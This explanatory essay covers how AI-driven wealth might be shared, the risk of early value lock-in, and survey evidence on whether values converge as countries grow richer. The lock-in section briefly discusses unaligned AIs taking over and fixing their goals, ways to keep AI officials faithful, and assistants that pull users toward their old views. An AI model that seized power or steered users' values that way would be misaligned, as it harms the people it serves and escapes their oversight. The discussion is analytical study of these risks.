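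Wages may also hold up better than pessimists expect. Suppose an hour of an AI's time produces $1,000 worth of research, and the AI can teach in six minutes a lesson that takes a human tutor an hour. Using the AI for the lesson would mean giving up $100 of research, so hiring the tutor is worthwhile at any price below $100. If the AI became ten times better at research and no better at teaching, the tutor could charge nearly $1,000. Goldstein and Salib conclude that, under these conditions, human pay rises as AI becomes more valuable.

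This works only while AI time is scarce. If anyone could run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour, the lesson would cost ten cents, and the tutor could charge no more than that unless parents preferred a human. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages could fall if AIs ran out of valuable work, or if AIs and people competed for the same scarce inputs, such as the land that grows the tutor's food. They also mention that demand for human service may grow with wealth. That would help the tutor as long as the parents had money, which again depends on ownership and taxes.

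*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies at three stages: when AI is only a tool, when it can do some essential tasks on its own, and when it can do all of them. It notes that a shortage of robots might help manual workers for a time, because machines may take longer to replace manual work than mental work. A wage tax could therefore still raise money in the second stage, but very little in the third. A government that waited until wages had collapsed would have to find new revenue just when its citizens needed it most.

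### What would keep the payments coming

Goldstein and Salib give good reasons to think a government would share the wealth as long as voters could dismiss it. But rulers also need a reason to keep holding elections they might lose. Acemoglu and Robinson's model relies on the vote being hard to take back. It would be much easier to take back if obedient machines replaced the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have needed.

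The owners' power to withhold taxes may not protect it either. A government can't easily make a striking engineer do good work, even by arresting her, but the computers in a data centre it seizes can carry on as before. Owners have the leverage of strikers only if they can shut the machines down, for instance because they alone hold the passwords, or because the police are still human and won't help with the seizure.

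Goldstein and Salib suggest that if one company owned all the AI, a democracy could expropriate it and share the proceeds. But this could also create the kind of state they say they are not describing, because the government would then own the source of the country's wealth, as a Gulf monarchy does. Norway's example is encouraging, but Norway still needs people to run its oil industry and the rest of its economy. A fully automated Norway would have to rely on its laws and habits alone, which no country has tried.

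Trammell and Patel, like Goldstein and Salib, think that ordinary people might keep some power because technology could give them more dangerous weapons. Ideally, ordinary people would be dangerous enough that rulers need their consent, but not so dangerous that they could wreck the world. That balance seems very hard to strike. If any angry citizen could engineer a virus, most other citizens might welcome surveillance to prevent it, and that surveillance would also make revolt impossible.

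Goldstein and Salib suggest that AIs with their own goals might conflict with rulers too, and that poor AIs might want taxes and transfers for themselves. A ruler who needed the AIs' support would have a reason to pay them. But he would have no reason to pay humans as well, unless the AIs insisted on it or the law made it hard to pay only the AIs.

Perhaps the payments would continue because they would be so cheap. Giving eight billion people $80,000 a year each would cost $640 trillion, or 6.4% of the $10,000 trillion economy. If that economy grew tenfold again, the same payments would cost 0.64% of it. Rulers who cared even slightly about other people might pay this without any pressure, in line with the satiation argument. People would then be comfortable as long as the rulers stayed kind, but would have no remedy if the rulers changed their minds.

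Broad ownership would be more secure than an allowance. Goldstein and Salib point out that redistribution itself spreads ownership, which makes the state depend on more of its citizens. But a narrow group of owners can use its influence to block redistribution and become narrower still. Much therefore depends on who owns the machines when human labour loses its value. *Token Taxes* argues for passing a tax on AI use before governments lose their incentive to do so. Trammell and Patel want governments to redistribute capital as well as the income from it, to spread both money and power.

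A government that wanted to keep sharing would still face competition from other countries. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries. One country raises its taxes, so all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes no more than a year.

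A country that shares its earnings with its citizens would fall behind even if nobody moved their money abroad. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size and earn 20% a year on their machines. One reinvests everything, and the other gives a quarter of its earnings to its citizens, who spend it on enjoying themselves. The first economy grows 20% a year and the second 15%, so after 50 years the first is about eight times as large.

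The citizens of the smaller economy would still be far richer than they were at the start, and they might be happy if their neighbour left them alone. Assadi observes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul. A country that was generous to its people could safely fall behind if it had a cheap and reliable defence. Without one, it would need a treaty that stopped its rivals from gaining an advantage by giving their own people less.

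## The case that early lock-in will settle the future first

Prosperity can bring the world into line with what people want only if it has enough time. In the savings example, the patient group needed about 240 years to go from 1% of all wealth to half. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that somebody permanently settles who rules, who owns what, or which values people must follow. The chance that all these questions are still open after 240 years is then about 30%. If the yearly chance is 2%, it is less than 1%. So even if the optimists are right about where a free and prosperous world tends to go, early lock-in could prevent it from getting there.

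Forethought thinks decisions of this kind could come within the lifetimes of people alive today. In August 2025 it cited forecasts from the website Metaculus that gave artificial general intelligence a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years. In an intelligence explosion, AI does the research that improves AI, so progress keeps speeding up.

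In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect this to squeeze a century of technological progress into less than a decade. People can't think ten times faster, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules, so decision-making would fall behind. They compare this to the past century's inventions arriving when they did, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

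This is a problem for the optimists because voters can't correct a mistake if a government makes it irreversible before the next election. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help people decide faster, but people would still need time to work out whether to trust the advice.

### What it would take to last a million years

An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million. If 99% of organisations close within a century, as Gwern's source estimated, the usual risk is about 65,000 times higher. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make an institution that durable possible. They do not claim that anyone will build one.

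A lasting institution would first need a record of what its founders wanted. A written constitution preserves the founders' words, but not what they would have said about a case they never imagined. With artificial general intelligence, the founders could store a whole mind that understood their aims, and later generations could ask it. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Digital error correction can keep a file intact for an extremely long time, and copies in many places would protect it from local accidents. The aims would then survive unless a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign destroyed every copy.

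The institution would also have to keep pursuing those aims. Human officials have other desires, such as for money, status or survival, and their successors have different ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that AI officials could eventually be more reliable, because their makers could design them to care about one thing, test them in simulated emergencies and perhaps read their thoughts. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and they acknowledge that nobody has solved it yet. If people never solve it but keep building more powerful AI, AIs with unintended goals might take over and lock in those goals instead.

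Even an AI that started out faithful would have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change its values. The institution could guard against this by restarting the original version for important decisions and telling it only what it needed to know. It could also put the question to several copies and follow the majority. If nine copies each had a 5% chance of misjudging a case, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong about 3 times in 100,000. But copies of the same mind might well fall for the same bad argument, in which case the vote would add little protection.

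As a last resort, the institution could keep its AIs away from any question that might change their values, even if this ended progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological progress, but if it did so too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable. However, careful moral thinking might lead everyone to similar conclusions. If so, institutions that allowed such thinking would end up with similar aims whatever their founders wanted, and only those that prevented it could preserve any set of values at all.

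Finally, nobody else must be able to overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers set up together and give the means to defend itself. The worst natural disasters might block out sunlight for a few years, which an AI civilisation could survive with other sources of energy. The institution would also need enough surveillance to prevent human or AI rivals from making weapons of mass destruction, building up comparable strength or escaping to unsettled parts of space. It could then last for millions of years and perhaps trillions, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation.

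Some of these steps are better supported than others. Engineers already know how to copy data with almost no errors, but the claim about faithful AI officials depends on research that may not succeed. The last step assumes a degree of agreement or conquest that has no precedent. The argument gives good reason to think extreme stability is possible, but leaves open how likely people are to reach that starting point.

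### From ten years to forever

Rulers may not need all of this at the start. In what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government that can probably stay in power for ten years uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If it has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it has about a 12% chance of surviving the first 20 periods, which total more than ten million years. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each period, its chance of never losing power is about 81%.

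So the decisive moment could come long before anyone can build a permanent institution. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* adds that a lock-in can grow in scope as well as duration. A group might at first secure only its own position and later fix particular laws. Or the whole world might agree on a few minimal rules that gradually lead to much stricter ones.

People with power have often tried to entrench it. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and their faith had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Well-meaning rulers might also be tempted to entrench their power, because staying in power helps them protect whatever they value. A democrat, for example, might think it reckless to leave open any chance of a future fascist government.

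There is much less historical evidence that people who try to lock in their values can succeed for long. Forethought suggests that the American founders may be an exception, since their liberal values have survived in modified form for about 250 years. If the United States led the development of advanced AI and used it to enforce those values, the founders would have shaped the distant future. But 250 years is only 0.025% of a million years.

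### Rulers, heirs and promises

Death has limited what even the most ruthless dictators could achieve. Forethought imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely. He could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He would also have had a selfish reason to protect the regime, because he would have expected to enjoy it for thousands of years.

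Values could become fixed even if everyone kept dying. According to an old saying, science advances one funeral at a time, because older scientists rarely change their minds and younger ones start afresh. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's values might end it, even with good intentions. If each couple gave their children the best moral views of the day, the next generation would have nobody inclined to question those views.

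People might also make their own values permanent. A believer could make herself permanently certain of her religion, or a party member could prove his loyalty by making himself unable to change sides. Others might do the same under social pressure, for instance if their neighbours expected them to acquire an unshakeable horror of racist or communist ideas. Some preferences would be self-perpetuating. For example, someone who chose to want to obey a particular teacher, and to keep wanting to, would have no reason to undo the change.

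Long-lasting promises between countries could have the same effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two states that program their automated armies to obey a treaty, or appoint "treaty bots" to enforce it. This could prevent a ruinous war, and it is close to how Assadi thought rivals might coordinate. Such a treaty is most useful if one side later wants to break it, but it could also last forever, which is most dangerous if both sides come to regret it.

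### The first claims in space

Ownership could become permanent more simply, if the first people to claim a resource could keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to Russia, which was a modest regional state in the mid-1500s. By 1900 it had expanded its territory fiftyfold, partly thanks to better weapons, and that territory still supports much of its power today.

Space offers far more to claim than Earth does. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so a country that first built industry elsewhere in the solar system could come to dominate the others without attacking them or making them poorer. Settlement of other galaxies might soon follow. About 10 billion galaxies are within reach, and sending a one-kilogram probe to each at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun produces in a minute.

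A small lead could become very large if growth kept accelerating. Suppose that an economy's size at time *t* is e raised to the power *t*², and that one country is a single unit of time ahead of another on this path. The ratio between their economies is then

e^((*t* + 1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t* + 1)

The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at *t* = 1 and almost 150 times as large at *t* = 2. If growth were exponential, with size equal to e to the power *t*, the ratio would stay at about 2.7. The difference matters for Goldstein and Salib's reply that first owners often lose their lead, because Rockefeller's rivals had decades to catch up with him while the economy grew at an ordinary pace.

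The leader would also have to hold what it had claimed. Forethought thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack, though it isn't confident. An attacker would have to move its forces across many light-years, giving the defender plenty of warning. The defender could meanwhile move its resources around at random and surround its system with dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light.

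Ideas could still cross secure borders, and owners could still trade or give things away, so secure borders alone would not amount to lock-in. But the final distribution would depend heavily on the original one. If people could keep whatever they found, whoever had the best spacecraft at the time would get most of what there was. An auction would favour whoever was richest. Even a fairer method would reflect whatever its designers happened to believe about fairness.

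### Lock-in that nobody plans

Values might also become fixed without a dominant government, through millions of separate decisions such as parents choosing their children's beliefs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that this could happen by default if there were no more technological surprises, people lived indefinitely, they could easily give AI systems any goal, and AIs with different goals competed equally well. New generations and inventions would then no longer change the mix of values, and competition would no longer favour some values over others.

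A milder form might already be possible with personal AI assistants. An assistant that knows what its user has always wanted can give her more of the same, and so make her slower to change her mind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model. Each user has values *V*, and her assistant has a picture of them, *M*. The values that would suit her best in current social conditions are *E*, and these change over time. In the simplest case, with one user and one assistant,

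d*V*/d*t* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

Here *w* is how quickly she adapts to new conditions, *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her, and *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards that picture. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence on her.

If conditions change at a steady rate, she ends up a fixed time behind them, equal to

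(1/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)

With *w* at 0.05 and no influence from the assistant, she is 20 steps behind. If *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, the model's default values, she is 40 steps behind. Raising *α* to 0.5 leaves her 120 steps behind. An assistant that learned faster would do less harm, and raising *λ* to 0.5 as well would bring her back to 40 steps.

Tomašev and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users with assistants, each with values along 60 dimensions, and added social influence and random changes of mind. They also tested shocks, in which the most suitable values changed all at once. Users took much longer to recover when assistants influenced them strongly and learned slowly. In one experiment, users with an *α* of 0.1 adapted quickly after an extreme shock, but those with an *α* of 0.5 still had values far from the most suitable ones when the run ended 120 steps later. They kept using their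 assistants heavily throughout. Because the assistants still agreed with them, these users had no sign that both were out of date.

Social institutions could slow down too. If laws and customs follow the average person's values, users who adapt slowly will slow changes in the very conditions they are supposed to adapt to. Under the paper's formula, if institutions respond to public opinion at the same rate at which people adapt, 0.05, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures such as new technology would otherwise produce. The fraction falls to a third when *α* equals *λ*, and to a seventh when *α* is five times *λ*.

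These results show delay, which is weaker than lock-in. In the simple equations, a user always catches up after a single shock, as long as *w* and *λ* are above zero. With the default *w* and *λ*, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 89 steps when *α* is 0.5, compared with every 14 steps when the assistant has no influence. If the users who seemed stuck followed these equations, they would have recovered in a longer run. The delay could still be serious if somebody made a permanent decision before those users caught up.

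The model also treats *E* as the right direction for people to move in, which Tomašev and colleagues admit is a limitation. If society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that kept its user attached to her old values would benefit her and everyone else. The researchers propose that assistants should do less to preserve a user's old values when she falls behind social change. But whoever decides what counts as falling behind could gain a lot of influence over everyone's values.

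### When everyone learns from the same machine

Assistants that learn separately from each user tend to preserve differences between people. A single system that learns from everyone could instead make people agree and make them far too confident. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of people estimating a quantity in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Each person collects their own evidence and also consults an AI that learns from everyone's beliefs.

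The trouble comes from double counting. Suppose Ann tells the AI that she thinks a bridge is safe, and the AI later tells her the same thing partly because she said so. If she treats its answer as independent evidence, she becomes more confident, and the AI then learns from her increased confidence. With *N* − 1 people and one AI, the group is certain to settle on a false answer if

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

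where *λ*₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and *λ*₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If the left-hand side is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. For 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for permanent error.

That low threshold, which falls further as the group grows, depends on the assumption that the AI gives each person's opinion the same weight however many people there are. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI did the same, so that *λ*₁ was 1/(*N* − 1), the condition would become *λ*₂ > 1, and people would go permanently wrong only if they trusted the AI more than themselves. That is a much stronger condition, though some people may well meet it on subjects they know little about.

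Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as population decline and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's views and reported back to them. Opinions on Ginsburg began in two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them had gathered around one position. The researchers had told the characters to trust an authority, so one would expect this result, and it illustrates the process better than it predicts how people would behave.

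Their more interesting evidence comes from real users. In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions, and stayed lower. This fits the theory, since each version had learned from newer human data. But a new version might also attract different users or encourage different uses, and in some cases variety increased over time. A narrower range of messages also doesn't show that people's values had narrowed, let alone that the change would be hard to reverse.

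AI can weaken beliefs as well as entrench them. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Whether chatbots entrench opinions will therefore depend partly on how companies design them and what users ask them to do.

### Will early influence wash out?

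Many people doubt that anything done now could have predictable effects in a million years. Empires, religions and borders have changed constantly, and Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution has ever dominated the whole world. Forethought replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest. The comparison shows that past turmoil is compatible with future stability, but it gives no reason to think that history will settle. The case for early lock-in therefore has to depend on the particular mechanisms that could cause it.

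Hanson thinks the case confuses two kinds of lock-in. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he reviews *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by the philosopher William MacAskill, who later wrote *Persistent Path-Dependence* for Forethought. Hanson says values could stop changing because an immortal power takes over the world and imposes its own. They could also stop changing if no one takes over and decentralised competition in a stable environment makes the fittest values the most common.

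Hanson thinks immortality is not enough for either takeover or stable values. Biologists until recently thought of bacteria as immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, clubs and cities can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software can also last forever, but programmers keep changing it and old programs stop working. Hanson therefore thinks MacAskill needs a scenario in which one AI improves so fast that it overpowers everyone else, which Hanson considers unlikely. Even then, he expects the winner to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

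Hanson's distinction is useful, but some of his examples are weaker than they look. A city changes because new people move in and its residents want new things, whereas an AI institution could restart the same officials at any time. Software mostly fails because the systems around it change, and a power that controlled those systems could keep them from changing. His doubts about a sudden takeover are harder to answer, though later writing on lock-in relies less on one. Forethought argues that several powers could each lock in their own territory, or bind one another by treaty.

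One reader of Forethought's summary asked what would happen if these immortal powers had conflicting values. They might fight until only some survived, which would be natural selection again on a longer timescale. The outcome depends largely on whether star systems really are easy to defend. If they are, each power could keep its territory and its values, and there would be little selection. If they are not, a power that stopped adapting would eventually lose to one that hadn't, and evolution would shape the future.

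Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible but conceded on his blog, Cold Takes, that his own main account of it was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since filled in much of the detail, but mainly about whether lock-in is possible. Estimates of how likely it is are still personal judgements. Forethought expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That could mean a one-in-three chance that everything gets settled, or near certainty that some things do. Either way, even Forethought, a leading advocate of the lock-in argument, expects much of the uncertainty to remain in 2100.

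### Whose preferences would last

Lock-in can serve the wishes of people alive today. Some forms of it are the only way they could keep the distant future as they want it, since later generations would otherwise be free to change it. Whether lock-in serves them depends largely on how many of them have a say when it happens.

A permanent dictatorship would preserve the wishes of one person alive today and exclude those of almost everyone else. Forethought worries that the people most likely to become dictators are unusually sadistic, narcissistic or ruthless, and that a dictator would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed. Permanent property rights could treat present people much better. If the world divided the reachable galaxies equally among the eight billion people alive today, each person could have one, and about two billion would be left over. That would satisfy almost any wish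 they had, but people born later would own only what earlier generations chose to give or sell them.

AI assistants that slow down changes of opinion would protect what people want now, which may not be what they would want after more thought. Suppose a woman tells her assistant at 25 that her career matters most to her. At 40 she begins to question this, but the assistant keeps finding her better jobs and reminding her how much she used to enjoy them. It has preserved the preference she stated at 25, perhaps by keeping her from her idealised one. Nobody's wishes would be safe if competition fixed the outcome instead, because the values that spread fastest might be ones no living person had held.

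Democracy might be the most attractive thing to lock in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give it as an example of a goal that an AI institution could preserve for a very long time. It would favour whoever is alive at the time over people alive today, since each generation could vote to change what the last one did. But this works only if voters can form their own views. If people alive today design their successors, whether children or AIs with the vote, elections could continue for a million years and always produce the result the designers wanted.

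## What surveys show about values and well-being as countries grow richer

If nobody locks in the future early, what people want will keep changing as they get richer. Growing prosperity is more likely to suit everyone if those changes bring people's wants closer together, or at least keep them compatible, and if people become more satisfied as their incomes rise. Researchers have surveyed people about their values and satisfaction for decades, but never in a society much richer than today's.

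The World Values Survey is the largest source on values. Since 1981 its interviewers have asked representative samples of adults in more than 100 countries about subjects from religion to what children should learn at home, drawing a new sample each time. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart found that two patterns account for over half the differences between countries on a wide range of these questions.

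He drew the patterns as the axes of a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People in traditional societies tend to be religious and patriotic, defer to authority, and reject divorce, abortion and suicide. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Where survival values prevail, people put economic and physical security first, trust others less, and want children to learn hard work. Where self-expression values prevail, people care more about quality of life, accept outsiders more readily, and want children to learn imagination and tolerance instead.

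### Security and self-expression

Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel explain the map by how secure people feel. People who have always taken food and safety for granted can care more about self-expression and choosing how to live than people who may go hungry next year. Inglehart and Welzel (2005) add in *Exploring the Unknown* that growth changes values in stages. The move from farms to factories mostly makes people more secular, and the later move from factories to offices and services makes them more attached to self-expression. Inglehart and Welzel expect secure, rich societies to keep moving toward the secular and self-expressive corner of the map, while poor ones may not move at all.

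Much of this change would come from one generation replacing another. Suppose 60% of young adults but only 20% of the oldest think divorce is acceptable, and each year young people replace 1.5% of the adult population as the oldest die. Support would rise by 0.6 percentage points a year, or six points in a decade, even if nobody changed their mind.

Wealth is closely associated with self-expression values. In Inglehart and Welzel's analysis, economic measures alone explained 76% of the variation between countries on the self-expression axis, while cultural heritage alone, such as a Protestant or Confucian past, explained 53%. Together they explained only 79%, because rich countries often share a heritage and nobody can cleanly separate the two influences. On the traditional to secular-rational axis, heritage alone explained 56% of the variation, compared with 33% for economic measures.

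Inglehart and Welzel then used wealth, the types of jobs people do, years of communist rule and cultural zone to predict where 64 countries would appear on the map in the 1999–2001 survey. On average, the predicted and actual positions fell within a circle covering less than 2% of the map. That is impressive for social science, but it is weaker evidence about wealth than it looks. The adjustment for each cultural zone came from earlier surveys, so some of the accuracy came from countries staying roughly where they were. Comparing rich and poor countries also can't show that a poor country will come to resemble the rich ones once it has their income.

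### What the past leaves behind

Inglehart himself expected differences between countries to persist. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, studied 65 societies with three-quarters of the world's population. They found that development tends to make people more tolerant, trusting and inclined to take part in politics, but that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past has a lasting effect on a society's values.

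A country's religious history influences people's values even if they no longer go to church. Inglehart and Baker found that values differ much less between religious groups within a country than between countries. They concluded that religion had once shaped each country's culture, and that schools and the media now pass that culture on to everyone, believers or not.

Historically Protestant countries in Europe score about half a standard deviation higher on both axes than their wealth and political history would predict. Formerly communist countries are more secular, but also more concerned with survival, than their incomes suggest. *Modernization's Challenge to Traditional Values*, a University of Michigan summary of the survey, describes Americans as much more traditional than people in any equally prosperous society, so industrialising countries are not generally becoming like America.

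Inglehart thought countries' values were moving in the same direction but not getting closer together. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) still describes this pattern, with countries' relative positions "astoundingly stable" while humanity as a whole becomes more secular and self-expressive.

### Growing apart

More recent work suggests that the paths have not been parallel. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) starts from a 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev, which used 406,185 people's answers to the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves of the survey. The answers came from 76 countries and were collected between 1981 and 2022.

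Jackson and Medvedev put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers within each country, and measured how far apart the countries were by the standard deviation of those averages. For example, three countries might average 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on whether divorce is justifiable, and later average 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The standard deviation would triple, from 0.1 to 0.3, although no country had become less accepting of divorce.

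Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The variation between them rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The seven questions with the sharpest divergence also included divorce, suicide and abortion. All seven are closely related to what Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. Answers to questions that mainly separated secular from religious people did not diverge significantly faster than answers to other questions.

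The gap in values opened mostly between rich Western countries and everyone else. When interviewers first asked, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the most recent surveys, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. Jackson and Medvedev tested several features of countries, including income per head, inequality, political rights and globalisation, and only income per head predicted how unusual a country's values were. This link held in Europe but was not significant in Asia or Africa, so wealth alone does not seem to have made the West unusual.

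Even so, countries with similar incomes have held similar values throughout the period. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike. The standardised association between geographic closeness and similarity in values roughly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.35. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found a comparable split within Europe between 1990 and 2014, as a new political divide replaced the one between communist and capitalist countries. Talhelm notes that European Union members grew more alike, while the gap between them and other European countries widened.

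The survey added more varied countries over time, which could by itself make values appear to diverge. Jackson and Medvedev checked for this by following the same 33 countries from the 1990s to the 2010s. The divergence remained, but in that group it took place between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change afterwards. Their measure counts each country once, so a country of three million people has the same weight as China. That is reasonable for studying cultures, but it doesn't show whether two people picked at random from the world's population disagree more than they used to.

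Values in two places can move in opposite directions and still grow closer. Between 2000 and about 2020, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada, so the gap shrank from 34 percentage points to five. Talhelm cites these trends as a sign that wealth affected the two places differently, which may well be true.

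### Water on a seed

Talhelm explains the divergence by arguing that modernisation can give people the resources to act on values they already have. A poor family may live with its grandparents because it can't afford anything else. If it becomes rich, it might buy two flats in different cities or one large house for everybody. The historian Fernand Braudel similarly suggested in the 1960s that poverty had kept medieval civilisations within a narrow range of possibilities.

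Talhelm tests the idea in China, where some regions have long grown rice and others wheat. Rice needed shared irrigation and a lot of labour, so villagers had to cooperate closely, and people in rice regions still tend to be more collectivist. From 1982 to 2020, while Chinese income per head rose about a hundredfold, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and a census index of collectivism grew from 0.18 to 0.38. The index includes measures such as divorces, people living alone and three-generation homes. Rice provinces grew slightly faster than wheat provinces, so faster growth in the wheat provinces does not explain the stronger correlation.

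This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. With only about 30 provinces, correlations of 0.18 and 0.38 could easily differ by chance. A higher correlation also means rice predicts collectivism more reliably, which could happen even if the provinces were becoming more alike.

Economists who surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries found that men and women differ more in traits such as patience, altruism and willingness to take risks in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.67. The gaps were among the largest in Sweden and Canada and among the smallest in Pakistan and Ghana. This gives some support to the idea that people with more money and freedom act more on whatever preferences they have. But the pattern may also arise because people in different countries understand the questions differently or compare themselves with different groups.

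Talhelm doesn't expect the seed model to apply to everything. Growth reduces birth rates and increases divorce almost everywhere, probably because these depend directly on money. A wife with her own wages can afford to leave an abusive husband, however people in her culture view divorce. Opinions about God or obedience cost no money to keep, so Talhelm expects them to follow local traditions more often.

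### One direction, different speeds

Countries can also grow apart for a time simply because some of them change earlier. Suppose acceptance of divorce follows the same S-shaped curve everywhere, but starts later in some places:

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *m*)/15))

Here *t* is the year and *m* is the year in which acceptance reaches 50%. If *m* is 50 in one country and 90 in another, the gap between them is 3 percentage points in year 0, 58 points in year 70, and 3 points in year 140. A researcher with data for only the first 70 years would see the two countries diverge sharply, even though both were approaching the same level of acceptance.

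Hong Kong and Canada both had an income of about $25,000 per head in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Jackson and Medvedev treat this as evidence that wealth affects regions differently. But Hong Kong's score in 2020 was still slightly below Canada's in 2000, so Hong Kong could be following the same path as Canada, somewhat more than 20 years behind.

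Inglehart and Welzel's theory gives a reason for such a delay. It holds that people form their values when young, so their values depend on how secure they were as children. A 70-year-old in Hong Kong grew up in a much poorer place than a 70-year-old in Canada, even though the two places are now equally rich. If the theory is right, values in Hong Kong should keep changing for decades after its income has caught up.

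The delay and seed explanations lead to different predictions, but 40 years of surveys can't yet distinguish between them. Divergence has recently levelled off, which could happen whether the gap is about to close or will stay open. Pakistan is harder to explain as a latecomer because support for obedience has risen there.

### Disagreement within countries

Differences between countries may not stop people from getting what they want, because each country can have its own laws. Disagreement within a country is more of a problem, because people there live under the same laws. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which grew in some and shrank in others. In *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, Rigoli (2025) examined whether this disagreement depends on wealth by comparing the spread of answers within each country with income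 per head. The analysis used up to 339 combinations of country and survey wave and adjusted for inequality, population and survey date.

People in richer countries disagreed less with one another about economic policy, immigration and women's right to work, and they placed themselves closer together on the left-right scale. They disagreed more about abortion, divorce, homosexuality and suicide. Rigoli's estimates imply that in a country ten times as rich, the standard deviation of answers on a scale from 1 to 10 is about 0.36 points larger for those four moral questions, 0.32 points smaller for left-right position and 0.09 points smaller for economic policy.

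The reason may be that disagreement is greatest when a change of opinion is half complete. If 10% of people accept abortion and everyone else rejects it, most pairs of people agree. The same is true at 90%, while at 50% any two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. Rigoli's results fit this pattern for the moral questions. People in poor countries mostly reject abortion and divorce, while people in rich countries are divided. People in rich countries now largely agree on women's right to work, while those in poor countries are still divided. If opinion on abortion goes the same way, conflict over it in rich countries could fade.

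The pattern explains the other issues much less well. People in richer countries were also more likely to favour restricting immigration and to accept economic inequality, so wealth doesn't make people more liberal on every issue. Most disagreement also had little to do with social background, since age, sex, education and income together explained only 3% to 8% of the variation in the answers Rigoli tested this way.

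Rigoli compares countries at different levels of wealth, so the results mostly do not show what happens as one country grows richer. The left-right estimates also include a separate trend over time. At a given income, the spread of positions grew by about 0.09 points per wave, or about half a point over all seven waves. By these figures, even a country that became ten times richer in those years would have ended up more divided.

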